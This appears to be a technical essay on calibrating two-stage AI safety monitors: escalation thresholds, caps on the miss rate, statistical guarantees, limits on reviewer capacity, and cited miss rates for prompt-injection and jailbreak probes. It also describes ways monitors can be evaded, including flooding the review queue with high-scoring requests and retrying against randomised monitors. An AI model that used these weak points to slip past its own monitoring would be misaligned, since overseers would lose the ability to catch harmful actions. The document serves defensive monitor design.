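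The simple formula leaves out deep review's false alarms. If deep review wrongly flags a share f of harmless cases, and each false alarm costs H, the threshold becomes:

p > (c + fH) ÷ (sL + fH)

Suppose the AI reviewer wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases and each false alarm costs a user $1 in wasted time. False alarms then add about one cent to the cost of each review, which is 33 times the computing cost. For the $100 harm, the threshold rises from 1 in 317,000 to about 1 in 9,200.

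For serious harms, cheap AI review weakens the case for having a first stage. With L at $100,000, AI review is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1 in 9 million, even after counting false alarms. *StepShield* describes a system in which fixed rules settle 74.2% of steps and a language model judges the other 25.8%, which cuts the cost of monitoring 1,000 steps from 30 cents to about 8 cents. A developer worried about severe harm might reasonably pay the 30 cents to have the model judge every step. At a billion steps a day, however, that would add about $220,000 to the daily cost, and a stronger reviewer would cost more.

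A developer that applied the expected-cost rule literally to catastrophic harms would have to refuse nearly everyone. With L at $1 billion, refusing a request outright is cheaper than AI review if the chance of danger exceeds about 1 in 50 million, because review would still miss 5% of dangerous requests. The rule is good evidence that the threshold for such harms should be very low, but it cannot give a workable number.

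### Capping the miss rate

A developer can first decide how many dangerous cases it will tolerate missing, then escalate as few cases as that limit allows. This avoids having to put a number on the harm of a catastrophe. Doctors use a similar approach when they choose the troponin level below which patients can be sent home.

Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* sets out the usual version, in which the designer caps false alarms and then maximises detection, without needing to know the prevalence. For a safety monitor, the designer instead caps missed dangerous cases and then minimises false alarms. The best rule escalates the cases with the highest likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the case is dangerous divided by its probability if the case is harmless.

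To turn a tolerated number of misses into a requirement for the first stage, the developer needs the number of dangerous cases a year, which is volume multiplied by prevalence:

required first-stage sensitivity = (1 − tolerated misses ÷ dangerous cases) ÷ deep-review sensitivity

Suppose the system in the million-case example handles that many cases every day. It then receives 36,500 dangerous cases a year and misses about 5,300 of them. If one miss in 1,000 leads to a harmful event, there are about five such events a year. The table shows what the first stage would need to achieve to meet various limits:

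| Harmful events tolerated a year | Misses tolerated a year | First-stage sensitivity needed if deep review catches 95% | If deep review catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 90.8% | 87.2% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 96.6% | 92.7% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 99.5% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 1,000 | Impossible | 98.2% |

If the developer tolerates only one event a year, even escalating every case would not be enough, because deep review alone would miss 1,825 dangerous cases. The calculation also assumes that deep review does equally well on the extra cases it receives.

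### What a statistical guarantee covers

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* describes a method for choosing a threshold from labelled examples. The method mainly caps false alarms, which does not limit how many dangerous cases get through, but an appendix adapts it to cap misses. The developer collects dangerous examples, scores them with the monitor and chooses the threshold that escalates the fewest cases while keeping misses within the cap.

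The paper offers two strengths of guarantee. In the weaker one, the miss rate stays within the cap on average, across all the sets of examples that the developer might have happened to collect. The threshold must satisfy:

(misses + 1) ÷ (dangerous examples + 1) ≤ cap

The stronger guarantee keeps the miss rate within the cap for, say, 95% of those possible sets. For a cap of 1%, a standard binomial calculation gives these limits:

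| Dangerous examples | Misses allowed for the average guarantee | Misses allowed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Too few examples |
| 300 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 4 |

A strict cap can be expensive. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, applied one to language models that answer only "block" or "allow". These models give no score to threshold, so the researchers searched for instructions that would keep misses below a cap with 90% confidence. In one test, the models had to spot malicious instructions hidden in otherwise harmless material:

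| Cap on misses | GPT-4o mini: attacks missed | Harmless cases blocked | GPT-5.4 mini: attacks missed | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 42% | 1% | 22% |
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 20% | 14% | 18% | 11% |

Every result met its cap. Blocking 42% of harmless material would make most products unusable, but a two-tier system would send that material to deep review instead of blocking it.

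The guarantee assumes that the labelled dangerous cases and future ones are random draws from the same pool. If future cases differ from the labelled ones, the real error rate can exceed the cap.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found this problem with false alarms when testing a probe that predicts whether an AI agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. A threshold calibrated to keep false alarms below 10% produced them in 18.7% of new cases. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested a similar method on tasks such as extracting data from text. When moved from one dataset to another, the method exceeded its error limit in 14 of 16 attempts.

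Jawad and colleagues warn that the guarantee may no longer hold if the attacks, the users or the judging model change. It also does not cover attackers who adapt. The instructions certified at 10% for GPT-4o mini still let through no more than 7% of attacks when attackers had 100 tries at each, but this was a test result and not part of the guarantee.

### Filling the reviewers' queue

A developer with a fixed number of reviewers can escalate the highest-scoring cases until the reviewers are fully occupied, as the Dutch bowel screening programme did when it raised its threshold to match its clinics' capacity. This prevents backlogs, but it makes the miss rate depend on how busy the service is.

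Suppose deep review can handle 50,000 cases a day. The top 5% of scores include 90% of dangerous cases, the top 2.5% include 82% and the top 1% include 70%. If traffic grows and the number of reviewers does not, the first stage clears many more dangerous cases:

| Cases a day | Share escalated | Dangerous cases | Dangerous cases cleared | First-stage miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
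| 2 million | 2.5% | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| 5 million | 1% | 500 | 150 | 30% |

Traffic grows fivefold and first-stage misses grow fifteenfold, although no one has decided to accept a higher miss rate. An attacker could cause a similar loss by sending 25,000 harmless requests written to score highly. On a day with a million other cases, these would take up half the queue and raise the miss rate from 10% to 18%.

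Small errors in estimating the false-alarm rate can also fill the queue. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter that sends 500 legitimate emails a day to analysts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the true rate is 1.5%, the analysts receive 750. They must then leave 250 unread, read faster or raise the threshold.

A capacity limit also puts an implicit price on harm. In the previous section, doubling escalation from 50,000 to 100,000 cases sent reviewers 5 more dangerous ones. At $5 a case, the extra reviews would cost $250,000. If reviewers still caught 95% of dangerous cases, they would stop 4.75 of the 5, at about $53,000 each. A developer who declines to pay that values preventing each dangerous case at less than $53,000, which may be reasonable for fraud but not for help with a biological weapon.

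The same calculation can help divide reviewers between several kinds of danger. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) proves that, for a chain of increasingly expensive models, the best thresholds all give the same expected gain per unit of extra cost. For a safety team, this means moving reviewers from fraud to biology if the last hour spent on biology prevents more expected harm than the last hour on fraud.

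### Google DeepMind's error weights

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* sets the probe's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, misses 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. The researchers chose these weights because attacks are very rare. They want the probe to almost never flag ordinary requests, but they accept occasional false alarms on questions that resemble attacks.

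They had first given misses a weight of 1, but changed it because miss rates were extremely high. For the probe design they selected, the change had these effects:

| | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Gradually malicious conversations missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Requests disguised by another AI model missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

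A weight ten times as large for false alarms may sound as if the researchers think a false alarm is worse than a miss. But the weights apply to rates, and a given false-alarm rate affects far more requests than the same miss rate. The implied cost ratio is:

cost of one miss ÷ cost of one false alarm ≈ (5 ÷ 50) ÷ prevalence

The weights make one miss count as much as about 1,000 false alarms if one request in 10,000 is an attack, and about 100,000 if one in a million is.

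At a prevalence of one in 10,000, the change from 1 to 5 would catch about 8 more short attacks per million requests and flag about 4,900 more ordinary requests. That is roughly 600 false alarms for each extra attack caught, which is worthwhile for many kinds of cybercrime.

These weights would be much too lenient for a catastrophic harm. If a false alarm costs a user $1, a ratio of 1,000 puts the loss from a miss at $1,000. If the expected loss per miss were $100,000, misses would need ten times the weight of false alarms instead of a tenth. The weights also suit a final decision to block better than a decision to escalate, because deep review can correct a first-stage false alarm before the user notices.

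Anthropic's two-classifier system limits misses at the first stage and limits false alarms at the second. Cunningham and colleagues set the second threshold so that the larger classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of conversations in a public collection.

The acceptable miss rate also depends on what the monitor replaces. Anthropic considers auto mode, with its 17% miss rate, a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run Claude Code with no checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully approve every action.

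### A procedure with numbers

A developer can combine the three rules by capping misses for severe harms, weighing costs for lesser harms and treating capacity as a limit on the total. Suppose a chatbot service handles a million exchanges a day. About one a day seeks serious help with a weapon of mass destruction, and about 100 seek help with crimes that cost victims $100 on average. An AI model does the deep review. The developer could then proceed as follows:

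1. **Set the threshold for severe harms.** Experts label 1,000 severe examples that the developer has not used in training. The developer chooses the highest threshold that misses no more than 4 of them, which puts the first-stage miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Suppose this escalates 70,000 exchanges a day.
2. **Set the threshold for lesser harms.** The developer uses the expected-cost rule with false alarms included, and escalates exchanges with more than a 1 in 9,200 chance of danger. Suppose this adds 30,000 a day.
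3. **Escalate some cleared cases at random.** The developer sends 10,000 of the remaining 900,000 exchanges to deep review, whatever their scores. The total is now 110,000 reviews a day, or 11% of traffic.
4. **State an upper bound on misses.** The developer tests both stages together on 1,000 new severe examples. If they miss 30, the system miss rate is at most about 4% with 95% confidence. With 365 severe requests a year, that is up to 15 misses, provided that real requests resemble the examples.
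5. **Decide in advance when to reset the thresholds.** Each trigger should be something the developer can observe, such as a new model version or a confirmed severe miss.

If 15 misses a year is too many, the developer needs a better deep review. Lowering the first-stage threshold will not help much, because the first stage probably accounts for only about 4 of the 30 misses in the test.

The random sample is more informative about lesser harms than severe ones. If the first stage misses 20 of the 100 lesser cases a day, the sample should reveal about six misses a month. For severe harms, a month of 300,000 clean reviews would show only that there are probably no more than nine misses a day. The developer expects only one severe request a day, so the sample could reveal a large unexpected problem but could not confirm the 1% cap.

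A rare category can have a high miss rate even when the overall cap is met. If only 50 of the 1,000 severe examples involve nuclear weapons, all 4 misses could be among them, a miss rate of 8%. Separate caps would solve this but require at least 299 examples per category. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets separate thresholds for each kind of data that AI agents pass to software tools, but when it used a 1% limit, it had to pool rare categories because they had too few examples.

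For AI agents, the developer must also decide whether a threshold applies to each action or to a whole task. Gao calculates that if a monitor has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless action, it will flag 40% of harmless ten-action tasks. A threshold that escalates few harmless actions could therefore still escalate a large share of harmless tasks.

Useful triggers for resetting the thresholds include:

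- The developer changes the chatbot, the first stage or the deep-review model.
- The number of exchanges above the severe threshold moves by more than 20% and stays there for a week.
- Experts confirm a severe miss, whether it comes from the random sample, a user report or a planted test.
- Testers discover a kind of attack that is absent from the labelled examples.
- Three months pass without a new test.

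*Beyond Aggregate Risk* suggests a more precise trigger for recalibrating when inputs change. The developer measures how far recent inputs differ from the calibration data, and recalibrates when the difference approaches the point where the old threshold would break its limit. This avoids recalibrating after every small change.

The developer also needs a plan for when the review queue is full. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats the queue's capacity as part of a monitor's settings. In this example, the developer could raise the threshold for lesser harms, keep the threshold for severe harm unchanged, and record how many extra misses it expects. If people did the deep review, the developer would also have to check that a longer queue had not made them less accurate.

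### Objections

Nobody knows the prevalence of dangerous requests, and some of these calculations depend on it. If one case in 5,000 were dangerous instead of one in 10,000, a deep review that catches 95% of the dangerous cases it receives could not meet the earlier target of three harmful events a year. A cap on the miss rate is more robust because a developer can set it using dangerous examples alone. The developer should then convert that rate into yearly misses for several plausible prevalences and publish the whole range.

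Finding out what the first stage misses unavoidably involves some loss of privacy, because random escalation selects conversations that gave no sign of danger. In the example, an AI model would read 10,000 of these a day. If it wrongly flagged 1%, experts would read about 100 harmless conversations a day to find the real misses. The developer can remove names before experts see the text and delete it soon afterwards. It can also take a smaller sample, but reaching the same upper bound would take ten times as long with 1,000 conversations a day as with 10,000.

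*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* warns that if a monitor decides at random, attackers can repeat a request until they get a favourable result. The random sample here doesn't have this weakness, because it only adds reviews and never clears a case that the threshold would have escalated.

Lower thresholds also inconvenience legitimate users, though less than the escalation rate suggests. In Anthropic's system, the probe escalates about 110 exchanges for every one the system refuses, so most people whose exchanges go to deep review never notice.

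The refusals affect some users more than others, however. Google DeepMind's selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions, so a security researcher would face about ten times as many false alarms as other users. A developer can reduce this burden by verifying professionals and giving them a higher threshold for lesser harms. For severe harms, the stricter threshold should apply to everyone, because an attacker who obtained a verified account would also benefit from the exception.
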